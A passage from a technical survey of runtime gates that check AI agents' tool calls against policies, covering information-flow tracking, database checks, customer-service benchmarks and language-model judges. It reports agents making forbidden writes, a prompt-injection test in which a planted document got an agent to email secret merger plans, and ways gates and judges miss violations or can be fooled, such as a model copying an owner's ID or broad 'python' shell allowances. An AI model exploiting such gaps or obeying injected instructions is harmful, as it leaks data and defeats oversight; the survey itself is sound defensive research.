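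Suppose the agents make n edits and then n merged versions of the code, each of which may include any of the edits. If one passing scan covers version i and another covers every edit except j, a later push is allowed exactly when version i includes edit j. The gate must therefore store n² yes/no facts, one for each pairing of a version with an edit. With k bits for each edit and each version, it has only 2kn bits, which is too few once n exceeds 2k. Each version needs a list of the edits it includes, and these lists contain the part of the transitive closure that the rule uses.

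A response can depend on information that doesn't justify it, however the gate stores that dependence. In another test of FORGE, an agent may give project data to a client only if the response depends on a vice president's approval. One mark is enough to check this, but the rule doesn't check what the approval was for. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a tool's output can influence a decision without supporting it.

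### How FORGE performed

The most relevant test of FORGE used MALADE, a system in which five specialised agents assess whether a group of drugs is associated with a health outcome. An agent had to get a supervisor's approval before querying the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labels, and approval didn't carry over to a new session. Palumbo and colleagues ran three questions five times each with GPT-4.1. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries without FORGE and none with it, and all 15 answers were correct in both settings. FORGE increased the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because blocked agents had to request approval and try again.

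A smaller test used the rule about untrusted input and sensitive data. A document contained instructions for a GPT-4.1-mini agent to email secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent sent the plans in all five runs. With FORGE, the agent never succeeded in sending them, and it still completed a harmless email task in all five runs. The test used only one attack text and a small model, so it mainly confirms that the gate works as designed.

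The AgentDojo test was much larger, though each run had only one agent. For each guard, the researchers ran GPT-4o five times on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks. They compared two policies in FORGE. One, taken from the FIDES system, prohibits consequential calls once the agent's context contains untrusted text. The other checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. The table shows the results when the user's request was repeated to the agent after each batch of tool results.

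| Guard | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, checks on each action | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The FIDES policy marks an agent's whole context. Ordinary tasks require the agent to read messages and web pages, and afterwards almost anything useful counts as tainted. With the more specific checks, agents completed nearly twice as many tasks, and about as many attacks were stopped. With a simple list of tools, agents completed more tasks than under either approach, but more attacks succeeded.

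On customer-service tasks with three newer models, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. The median decision took less than one millisecond when 32 agents ran at once. The graph can become large. For example, a history of 1,000 messages, each depending on all earlier ones, has almost 500,000 direct edges.

FORGE's guarantee also requires a complete graph. An extra edge can block a legitimate action, but a missing edge can let confidential data out. If two agents exchange text through a channel that FORGE doesn't observe, the rules can't account for that influence.

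### The same problem inside a database

An agent that writes database queries can combine thousands of records in a single call. The gate may receive the query but no information about which records contributed to each row of the result. For this reason, *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) moves the check into the query.

In the main example, an agent copies business expenses from a table of receipts into a tax table. US law limits the deduction for meals to 50%, so a row derived from a meal receipt must not contain a larger deduction. Restricting access to meal receipts wouldn't help, because the agent has to read every receipt. Checking only the tax table wouldn't work either, because the expense category is recorded only on the receipt.

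Database theory describes the origin of a row with a formula. If a row combines one customer t with two orders s₁ and s₂, its provenance is

t·s₁ + t·s₂

In a formula that tracks which records produced a result, multiplication joins records that contributed together, and addition joins alternatives or the terms of a total. To save time, a database may compute t·(s₁ + s₂) instead of t·s₁ + t·s₂. The result is the same, but records appear three times in the first formula and four times in the second, so the verdict of a policy based on that count could depend on which formula the database used. Data flow control therefore multiplies the formula out and lets policies refer only to the resulting products.

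Recording full provenance can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. Summers avoids this by rewriting the query so that the database evaluates the policy while it computes the result. Across five database systems, this added almost no overhead on average to a standard set of queries. However, the test policy was simple, and at least one query slowed noticeably because the rewrite had to replace an efficient operation.

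The method covers one query at a time, and only queries without negation or recursion. If the agent first copies the receipts to an intermediate table and fills the tax table from there, the second query no longer reads the receipts, so the meal rule doesn't apply. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab that did the work, lists this as an open problem.

Taint marks could close the gap for the meal rule if each intermediate row recorded whether it came from a meal receipt. Another example policy allows a figure to be released only if it combines data from at least two users. A yes/no mark isn't enough for this policy, because two rows that each come from a single user may both come from the same user. The mark has to contain either the single user's name or the word "several". If the policy required K users, the mark would need room for K − 1 names.

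*Environment Steering*, a later paper from the same laboratory, also stores the agent's prompts, tool calls and results as database tables. A policy can then require that a product in the shopping cart comes from the user's own order history. On four benchmarks, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. The paper does not address data flows that pass through tools, leaving them for future work. According to the paper, current benchmarks contain only simple data flows. They therefore provide little evidence about how often agents need rules for long chains.

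### Why non-interference takes two runs

Tracking dependence doesn't stop every leak. Suppose C passes its summary to B only if the forecast is bad. The gate then blocks B's weekly email to the customer in bad weeks and allows it in good ones. The customer can learn the forecast from whether the email arrives, even though the gate has enforced its rule correctly.

Non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, requires that confidential data make no difference to what outsiders observe. *Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation* (2024) states this as a condition on every pair of runs. If both runs start with the same public values, they must end with public values that match each other.

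No monitor of a single trace can decide whether a system satisfies non-interference. Suppose two agents read in a confidential file whether a merger will happen, then answer a customer's question. The first always answers "yes". The second answers "yes" if the merger will happen and "no" otherwise. If the merger will happen, both agents produce the same trace, so a monitor must give them the same verdict, even though only the first satisfies non-interference. *Hypercontracts* (2021) classifies non-interference as a 2-safety property, which means that two runs are enough to show a violation.

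Language models often sample their words at random, so two runs with the same public input may differ even if the agent never read the file. *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (2023) describes generalised non-interference, a weaker requirement for systems that make random choices. For any two runs, there must be a third with the public events of the first and the confidential events of the second. Even a monitor that compares many runs can't refute this by observation alone, because the missing third run might still occur.

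A system can still enforce non-interference by controlling how the program runs. In secure multi-execution, which Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens proposed in 2010, a second copy of the program runs with dummy values in place of the confidential data, and the system releases public output only from that copy. For an agent, only a copy without access to the forecast could email customers. This would roughly double the number of model calls, and that copy couldn't use the forecast even where the company would have approved it.

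## Customer-service rules that depend on database records

In the sales forecast example, the company could reclassify a file while its agents were working, so the gate had to use information that none of them had produced. A gate for a customer-service agent normally needs such information. For example, whether the agent may change a booking depends on which ticket the customer bought weeks earlier, which is recorded in the airline's database.

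τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues built in 2024, and its successor τ²-bench (2025) test agents on this kind of work. In each task, the agent gets a written policy, a set of tools, and a database of customers with their orders or bookings. The simulated customer sometimes asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a nonrefundable ticket. Afterwards, the benchmark checks whether the database is in the right state. τ²-bench has 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks.

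An agent that completes a task once may fail the next time, so the benchmark also reports pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the fraction of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded.

Under the airline policy, whether a customer may cancel depends on the fare, the time since booking, travel insurance, and whether the customer has flown part of the trip. The agent may never change the number of passengers. Under the retail policy, the agent must first identify the customer. It may then cancel or modify only pending orders, and accept returns or exchanges only for delivered ones. Both policies require the agent to get the customer's agreement before changing anything, which is why Kekatos found so many approvals in τ-bench runs.

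The retail tools enforce many of these conditions and return an error if an order has the wrong status, but the airline tools mostly don't. For example, `cancel_reservation` can cancel any existing booking, even if the policy forbids it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls such tools "policy-permissive". In the paper's airline tests with GPT-4o mini, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool returning an error.

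### The facts behind one decision

Suppose the agent proposes a call to `update_reservation_flights` for a customer who wants a later flight. A gate needs several facts to decide whether the policy allows the call.

| Fact | Where the gate can find it |
|---|---|
| Does the booking belong to this customer? | conversation and booking record |
| Is it a basic economy ticket? | booking record |
| Does the call change the flights, or only the cabin? | the call and booking record |
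| Do the new flights keep the same origin and destination? | the call and booking record |
| Has the customer already flown part of the trip? | flight records and the clock |
| Does the policy accept this payment method? | the call and customer's profile |
| Did the customer agree to these details? | conversation |

Some rules depend on more than one of these facts. Customers with a basic economy ticket can't switch to other flights, but they can pay for a higher cabin on the same flights if they haven't flown any of them yet.

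If the customer adds a suitcase, the gate also needs their membership level, because the number of free bags depends on membership and cabin. In the retail tasks, the gate has to account for earlier changes too, because once the agent has modified the items in an order, it can't modify that order again.

### Identical traces with different answers

Suppose that in two runs the customer gives the same booking number and agrees to the same new flights, and the agent makes the same call. The database lists an economy ticket in one run and a basic economy ticket in the other, and the policy allows the call only for the economy ticket. A gate that checks only the trace must give the same verdict in both runs, so it is wrong in one of them.

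Unlike in the earlier cases, more memory doesn't help, because even a gate that stores the complete trace never reads the deciding fact.

The designer can require the agent to look up the booking first. The result includes the ticket type, so the two traces now differ. But if an employee changes the booking after the lookup and before the agent's call, identical traces can again require different answers.

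The gate therefore has to read the record when the agent proposes the call. As in ContrAgent, ordinary code can pass yes/no facts, such as "basic economy" and "same flights", to a finite automaton. The automaton doesn't have to store them, because the code reads them again for every call.

### How many requirements code can check

*Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, by Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety or security of agents. It found that 49 give the agent no safety policy and 19 give it only a general aim, such as discretion, which together make up 85% of the benchmarks. Only five state concrete rules for the agent, and four of those are about customer service.

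A benchmark's labels can conflict when it has no written policy. CRMArenaPro's labels require the agent to refuse when asked whether a sales lead is qualified "considering the recent discussions", but to answer almost the same question when it begins "after assessing recent discussions". Hong and colleagues couldn't write a rule that fits both labels.

They then classified the requirements in three policies: the τ²-bench airline policy, one for an in-car voice assistant, and one for a medical-records assistant. Language models wrote the medical policy for the study. In the table, "enforceable" means that code can guarantee the requirement without a language model. The last column counts requirements that code can enforce just by checking a call's arguments, against the database if necessary.

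| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable | Argument and data checks suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 | 34 |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 16 |

Across the three policies, code can enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Only five, all in the medical policy, need call-order rules or information-flow tracking. For these policies, access to the right records matters more than the power of the automaton. But three policies are a small sample, and the researchers judged each requirement by hand.

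The other 33 requirements are mostly about what the agent says. Some prescribe a manner, such as a neutral tone, and others forbid making up information. Some set out a procedure for the conversation, such as asking who the customer is before asking about the trip. The rest need judgement. For example, the airline's agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably recognise every such request. A designer could enforce a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer has used the word "compensation".

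Hong and colleagues also built and tested the checks. Without them, GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable rule in 52% of the 50 airline tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 20%. The checks make such violations impossible. With them, task success rose from 36% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5, though neither change was statistically significant.

The ownership check relies on a customer ID supplied by the model. The modified tool compares this ID with the one in the booking to confirm that the booking belongs to the customer. A manipulated model could pass the check by copying the owner's ID from the booking. A gate that took the ID from the customer's login would avoid this.

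### Four checks written by hand

Reddy and colleagues wrote four short Python checks for the airline tasks. One blocks cancellations that the policy doesn't allow, one blocks baggage changes with the wrong charge, and one blocks any change to the number of passengers. These three need only the call's arguments and the current database. The fourth requires the agent to have read a record before writing to it, so it also has to track what the agent has already done in the run. When a check blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

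With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the checks raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. In a repetition with 750 runs, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The chance of five successes in a row rose from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

The checks can improve task success because a forbidden write usually leaves the database in a state that the benchmark counts as a failure. In one task, the customer gives a false time to get a cancellation. In each configuration tested, the agents passed all 16 runs of this task with the checks and at most one without them.

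The checks varied widely in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared the blocked calls with the benchmark's reference solutions. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, none of which are in the reference solutions. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them are in the reference solutions. Removing the baggage check slightly raised task success.

The agent may not find a permitted alternative even when a check correctly blocks its call. In one task, it kept triggering the same check and failed all five runs. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce most conditions, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a faulty check blocked corrected calls. If a check crashes, the gate logs the error and lets the call through, so a programming mistake can also disable a rule.

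The researchers tested the checks on the same 50 tasks they had written them for, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. They also didn't test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much.

### Rules compiled from the written policy

*NOMOS* automates most of this work. A language model reads the policy and proposes rules. Each rule names the tools it covers, a condition from a fixed list that people prepare in advance, and the policy sentence it is based on.

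A rule either blocks a call while its condition is true or blocks it until the condition becomes true. The difference matters when a fact is missing. "Block until the customer confirms" still blocks the call if the gate has no record of a confirmation, but "block if the ticket is basic economy" lets the call through if the gate has no record of the ticket type.

Ordinary code then compares the proposed rules with the tools' definitions. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. The agent could never have authenticated a customer under this rule, so the compiler exempted those two tools. The compiler found structural faults in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules. After it discarded or merged duplicates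 and unstable proposals, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test without any of the compiler's checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

The compiler can't check whether a rule matches the policy sentence it came from. The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` for every basic economy ticket. But the agent also uses that tool to change the cabin without changing the flights, which the policy permits. In a sample from successful runs, all 15 calls that the rule would have blocked were cabin changes. Blocking at least four of them would have been wrong. A language model judging the calls objected to the other 11 for different reasons, such as the payment method.

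The main test used Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, as both the agent and the customer. The researchers counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, so the count did not depend on the gate's own decisions.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
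| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

With the gate, the agent made 116 writes on the airline tasks instead of 353. Llama 3.3 70B gained more under the same ten rules, completing 46.8% of airline runs instead of 22.8%.

Missing confirmations accounted for 61% of the gate's refusals on the airline tasks and 84% on the retail tasks. A missing confirmation often can't be detected from the final database, so the benchmark gave full credit to 52 retail runs that broke a rule. The figures depend on how one reads the policy. The gate requires a separate "yes" for every change. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, only 36.8% of the ungated airline writes broke a rule, and the retail gain in the last row nearly disappears (47.1% without the gate, 47.8% with it).

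The gate can't enforce clauses that the compiler missed. Of the 40 retail violations it let through, 21 were of two such clauses, one limiting where refunds may go and one forbidding the exchange of an item for itself.

Accepting facts only from tool results and the user's messages can also make an agent fail at harmless tasks. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the gate stopped every attack but reduced success on harmless tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. These tasks often require the agent to act on a name or link it has found by reading, but the rules accept only names and links that the user mentioned.

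The researchers also compared the gate with a language model that reads the conversation before every write. They based this verifier on a system called PolicyGuard but built it themselves, so the original might perform differently. The verifier made 347 model calls in 250 airline runs, and the average run took 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 seconds with the gate. Each gate decision takes about 3 microseconds. The verifier and the gate did not differ significantly in task success. When the researchers used a local model as the verifier, the chance of five successes in a row was 16%, compared with 32% for the gate.

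### A gate with a proof

*LEANGUARD* uses policies written in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also prove theorems about their programs. Before each call, an adapter reads the current records from the database. Rules can test these records and refer to earlier events with operators such as "at some earlier point" and "continuously since". A rule can restrict an operator to events about one order or customer, which gives the rule per-key state.

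The gate allows a call only if a permission covers it, the call meets every requirement, no prohibition applies, and no error occurs during evaluation. Missing data counts as an error, so it blocks the call.

The researchers proved that the gate allows a call only when the policy, as defined in temporal logic, allows it. The proof covers every policy in the language and every possible history. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so the gate, unlike Agent-C, doesn't need a solver during the run. But the proof doesn't show that the policy itself is correct. For the τ²-bench tasks, the researchers drafted 45 rules with a language model's help and corrected them by hand, and the proof can't detect a rule they left out or misread.

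The researchers tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks each. Without the gate, the models made at least 33 writes that broke the formal rules, and with it they made none. The count of 33 excludes missing confirmations, which the researchers could not check after the fact, so it is not directly comparable to the 234 forbidden writes that Gemma made in 250 airline runs.

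The gate reduced task success from 72.7% to 68.9% when it only refused calls. When it also explained the refusals, success was 70.9%, not significantly below the rate without a gate. But on the retail tasks, success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with explanations. This may be partly because two of the rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, including one that limits how often the agent may modify an order. Those two rules accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that the gate stopped.

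Lean can also search for a permitted version of a blocked call. In recorded runs, the gate had refused 252 calls because of their arguments. For 88 of these, the search found an alternative and proved that the policy allows it. Most of the alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method. The search took a median of 2 milliseconds. No agent has used its results in a live run.

On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the gate reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. However, the agents had read-only access in this test, and their success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom results are more informative because harmless telecom tasks rarely require write access. The success rate on those tasks stayed at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

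### What the gate has to trust

A wrong record leads to a wrong decision, even if the gate's code is correct. The record must also be current. The checks by Reddy and colleagues and the adapter in *LEANGUARD* read the database when the agent proposes a call. *NOMOS* uses earlier tool results, so if another employee changes a booking after the agent's lookup, the gate may base its decision on the old version.

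The agent's own permitted calls change the records too. A customer with a basic economy ticket may pay for a higher cabin. The booking is then no longer basic economy, so a gate that reads only the current record will also let the agent change the flights. If the airline wants to prevent this, the gate has to store the fact that the booking used to be basic economy, which takes one bit per booking.

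Confirmations are harder to verify than bookings because verifying them requires interpreting what the customer agreed to. In the τ²-bench tests of *LEANGUARD*, a language model stood in for a confirmation screen. It sometimes recorded the agreement incorrectly, for example by leaving out the customer's price limit.

The gate also depends on how the written policy is translated into rules. In *NOMOS*, a strong language model judged 159 writes under the clauses in the handwritten rules and agreed with those rules on only about half. Of the 77 disagreements, 30 came from the model's factual errors, 43 from different readings of the policy, such as whether one "yes" covers several changes, and three from mistakes in the handwritten rules. The handwritten rules and the compiled gate also shared an error about cabin changes, so comparing the two could not reveal it.

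The record can also change between the gate's check and the write. *LEANGUARD* ties each confirmation to one version of the records and reserves the action before the tool starts, so the agent can't use a confirmation twice. But if another employee changes the booking after the gate's check, the database has to detect the change. The tool should check the version in the same indivisible step as the write, as Santos-Grueiro recommends for approvals. A designer can also move the whole rule into that step, so the rule no longer needs a separate gate. The airline and retail experiments don't test this risk, because only the agent changes the database in them.

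## Messages and code whose meaning decides whether a call is allowed

A gate can look up a customer's ticket type in a database, but no database records whether an email the agent has just written contains personal data. One policy in Ray depends on this because it forbids the email and payments assistant from ever emailing personal data to anyone who isn't on the approved list.

Checking the recipient takes one lookup. The condition on the content is a semantic predicate, a yes/no condition on the meaning of a text. Some personal data has a fixed format that a finite automaton can search for, such as a card number. But "the tenant downstairs has started chemotherapy" is also personal data, even though it contains no name or number.

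Adding states, registers or counters doesn't help, because the gate already has the whole text. If emails have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so a finite automaton could in principle store the right answer for each. But nobody has an exact rule for working out those answers. If something else supplied them, the policy would need only one live state. Ray's theorem on enforceable policies assumes that such answers are available and correct.

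### Tools that run code

The argument of a tool such as `run_python(source)` is a program, so a gate has to analyse that program to find out what the call will do.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits such analysis. It concerns properties that depend only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

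The same reasoning applies to effects such as uploading a customer file. For any program M that only calculates, we can write a second program that runs M and then uploads the file. The second program uploads the file if and only if M stops. A checker that could always predict uploads could therefore tell whether any such program M stops, which is impossible.

So no gate can read programs in advance and block exactly the harmful ones, however much memory it has. But a gate can still do a lot about code:

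- It can block every program that it can't prove harmless. It is then sound, but it also blocks some harmless programs.
- It can give the right answer for many of the programs that agents actually write, since the theorem only rules out a method that works for all of them.
- It can run a program for a limited time in an isolated copy of the environment and observe the result, although the real run may differ if the program reads a clock or a web page.
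- It can monitor the program as it runs and stop the upload when the program attempts it, as Schneider's monitors do. This requires no prediction.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the email rule, because an email isn't a program. The obstacle there is the lack of an exact definition.

Designers can avoid having to analyze code by giving agents narrow tools. If an agent only needs to add up a column of figures, a designer can give it `sum_column(file, column)` instead of Python. If the agent needs a shell, the designer can restrict which commands it may run. In their Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues required each policy to limit shell commands, for example to the search program `grep`.

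Such limits fail if they permit an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write rules for which shell commands it may run without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that many users had allowed every command that starts with `python`, which in practice allows almost anything.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a running program can reach. The program can do any calculation, but it can't upload a file if the sandbox has no network access. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes are safe but take a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't enforce the email rule if the program has a legitimate reason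 to send email.

### Structural rules on R-Judge

Kekatos used R-Judge, a set of 301 unsafe and 270 safe agent records, to test rules that do not judge meaning. At least one of the five general approval rules fired on 71 of the unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of the safe ones (16.3%). Most of the unsafe records involve private information, false information or dangerous advice, and the kinds of call they contain look ordinary. Rules about recipients could not have added much, because only 5.8% of the records identify a recipient or payee.

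The five rules scored low on R-Judge partly because of which rules were chosen. Their counts give an F1 score of about 34%, while the contracts that Xiao and colleagues tested reached 91.8% on R-Judge. Kekatos therefore goes too far in concluding that R-Judge shows the limit of rules that use only the structure of a trace. Still, the cases that the contracts missed also depended on the meaning of the text.

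### One yes/no question inside a fixed policy

The usual solution is to have a language model, called a judge, evaluate the condition that depends on meaning, while ordinary code enforces the rest of the policy. For the email rule, the code checks the recipient first and calls the judge to check the message for personal data only if the recipient isn't approved.

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise `notes.md` and email the summary to Alice. In a Sapien policy, code requires the agent to read that file first and then allows one email, to Alice's address. The judge answers only one yes/no question, whether the email is a faithful summary.

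Sapien tells the model that writes the policy to use a judge only for properties that code can't check. The gate consulted a judge an average of 0.6 times per AgentDojo task and 1.03 times per Toolathlon task. These calls added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds to an AgentDojo task, depending on the model. A judge can get even a narrow question wrong. In one task, a judge rejected a legitimate change to a rent "standing order" because the bank's records listed the order as a one-time payment.

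### Missed violations and false blocks

Ray's judges rate how likely an action is to violate a policy, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. The miss rate is the share of violations that the gate allows, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. A threshold of zero blocks every action. Raising the threshold lets through more harmless actions, but also more violations.

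The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, identifies the best trade-off between misses and false blocks. The lemma uses the ratio of how often violations receive a score to how often harmless actions do. The best gate blocks the scores with the highest ratios, and only enough of them to meet the target for misses. If the ratio rises with the score, a single threshold achieves this. Ray applies the lemma to show that no other rule based on the same information can have fewer false blocks at the same miss rate. To do better, a designer needs a better judge or more information.

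Even a low miss rate can be a problem over a long run. Suppose a judge misses 5% of violations, and a hijacked agent proposes 20 forbidden calls. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one call gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Errors on similar calls often coincide, so this is only a rough guide. Ray limits the miss rate for each of the run's H calls to δ/H to keep the risk for the whole run below δ without assuming independence.

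### Calibration that ended in blocking everything

To set a threshold, Ray uses a method called conformal calibration:

1. Have the judge score n known violations, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. For a target miss rate t, calculate (n + 1)t and round it down to a whole number k.
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold. If k is 0, block everything.

If new violations come from the same source as the known ones, the expected miss rate is at most t.

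Ray tested 23 judges on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which counted as harmless, and its 35 attacker goals, which counted as violations. The judges included Qwen2.5 in several sizes up to 32B (32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4o mini, Command A, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Nova Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Llama Guard 3 8B.

At the strictest target, a 5% miss rate, calibration made the gate block everything with all 23 judges. Ray attributes this to the small sample. Each calibration used half of the 35 violations, so n was 17 or 18. Setting a threshold requires (n + 1) × 0.05 to be at least 1, which takes 19 violations.

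However, a little more data probably wouldn't have made the gate useful. With 19 violations and a 5% target, the threshold is the lowest score among them. The 10% target already set the threshold this way, and with Gemma 2 9B it produced a miss rate of 1.0% and a false-block rate of 78.0%. A 5% target for a whole run of 20 calls would require at least 399 known violations.

The judges saw only a one-line instruction, not the conversation around it, which made the task hard because an attacker's request for a payment can look just like a user's. The chance that a judge scored a violation higher than a harmless item ranged from 66% to 86%, where guessing would give 50%. No judge was detectably better than Gemma 2 9B, which scored 81%, and larger models weren't consistently better than smaller ones.

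A second test supplied some of the missing context. Ray made 123 pairs in which the call and the instruction were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters ranked 96.7% of the pairs correctly, counting ties as half. One with 3 billion scored 56.1%, and one with 0.5 billion did no better than guessing.

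The results were also better on 60 tool calls that Ray wrote and labelled for the study, including some that sent personal data to unapproved recipients. At the 10% target, Qwen2.5 7B missed an average of 6.4% of violations and blocked 3% of harmless calls. Qwen2.5 3B missed a similar share but blocked 58% of harmless calls.

### From 45 successful attacks to 4

Ray also ran a gate with a live agent, Qwen2.5 7B, in 949 AgentDojo runs per setting. The judges were two sizes of Qwen2.5, each with a different threshold.

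| Judge | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 949 | 0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30 of 949 | 12% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4 of 949 | 78% | 18.0% |

Much of the drop from 45 successful attacks to 4 came from the amount of blocking, because a gate that blocks most calls will stop most attacks even if its judge can't detect them. If every attack depended on a single call, blocking calls at random at the same rate as the 3B judge in each environment would have let about 14 attacks succeed, which is more than the judge allowed but far fewer than 45. The reduction with the 7B judge wasn't statistically significant.

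No attack succeeded in the workspace environment even without a gate, so blocking could only do harm there. The 3B judge still blocked 85% of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Blocking can also cause attacks. In a repeat of 389 runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B gate, but five succeeded only with it, because the agent changed course after a block. Recorded runs therefore can't fully predict how a gate will perform. Ray illustrates this with two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation.

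### Newer judges

Ray's live tests used small models from 2024, which may not represent current judges. Claude Code's auto mode uses a more recent language model to decide whether to allow actions that the user would otherwise have to approve.

The version that Anthropic describes in its engineering post used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Fixed rules allow read-only tools and edits inside the project folder. The judge decides everything else. It first gives a quick answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. If that answer is "block", it processes the same input again, this time reasoning step by step.

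| | Ordinary calls blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step nearly eliminated false blocks but more than doubled the misses. The sample of real dangerous actions contained only 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the 17% miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly labelled it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

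The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. This keeps text injected into tool results from reaching the judge, but it also means the judge can't check whether the agent found a job number in a query result or invented it.

Anthropic reported further tests in August 2026. In one, each of 1,053 paid testers received a dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to real coding sessions. The judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public.

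Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so this is weak evidence about the judge. With GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, an automatic review mode lowered the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

Auto mode did much worse in an outside test by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich, who varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage a mistake could do. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary report, auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (19.8%). These figures cover the whole system, so they may include actions that the fixed rules allowed without sending them to the judge. Even so, the gap between 17% and 81% shows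 how much a miss rate depends on the test cases.

The same trade-off applies to models trained as judges. In Ray's tests, Llama Guard 3 8B, which Meta trained to detect harmful content, flagged 54% of AgentDojo's attacker goals and 10% of its user tasks. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared such models on content moderation, which is a different task from judging tool calls.

| Judge | False alarms | Misses |
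|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (mean) | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |

WildGuard and Aegis had lower rates of both false alarms and misses than the average general-purpose model. The other two had few false alarms but far more misses.

The text that a judge reads can also mislead it, so its miss rate may be higher against an attacker than the rate measured on ordinary violations.

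### How much damage a wrong answer can do

Tiffany and colleagues reply that a judge inside a fixed policy can do only limited damage, because it can only narrow what the policy allows. If D is the set of calls that the code allows and J is the set that the judge accepts, the gate allows

D ∩ J ⊆ D

In security tests, Sapien's policies ruled out most attacks even assuming every judge was fooled, but most of the remaining attacks depended on meaning.

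This reply holds only to the extent that D is narrow. In the example with Alice, a wrong "yes" can at worst send her one misleading or harmful email. Under the email rule, code alone would let any text go to anyone. If the judge misses personal data, a stranger receives it and the gate can't get it back.

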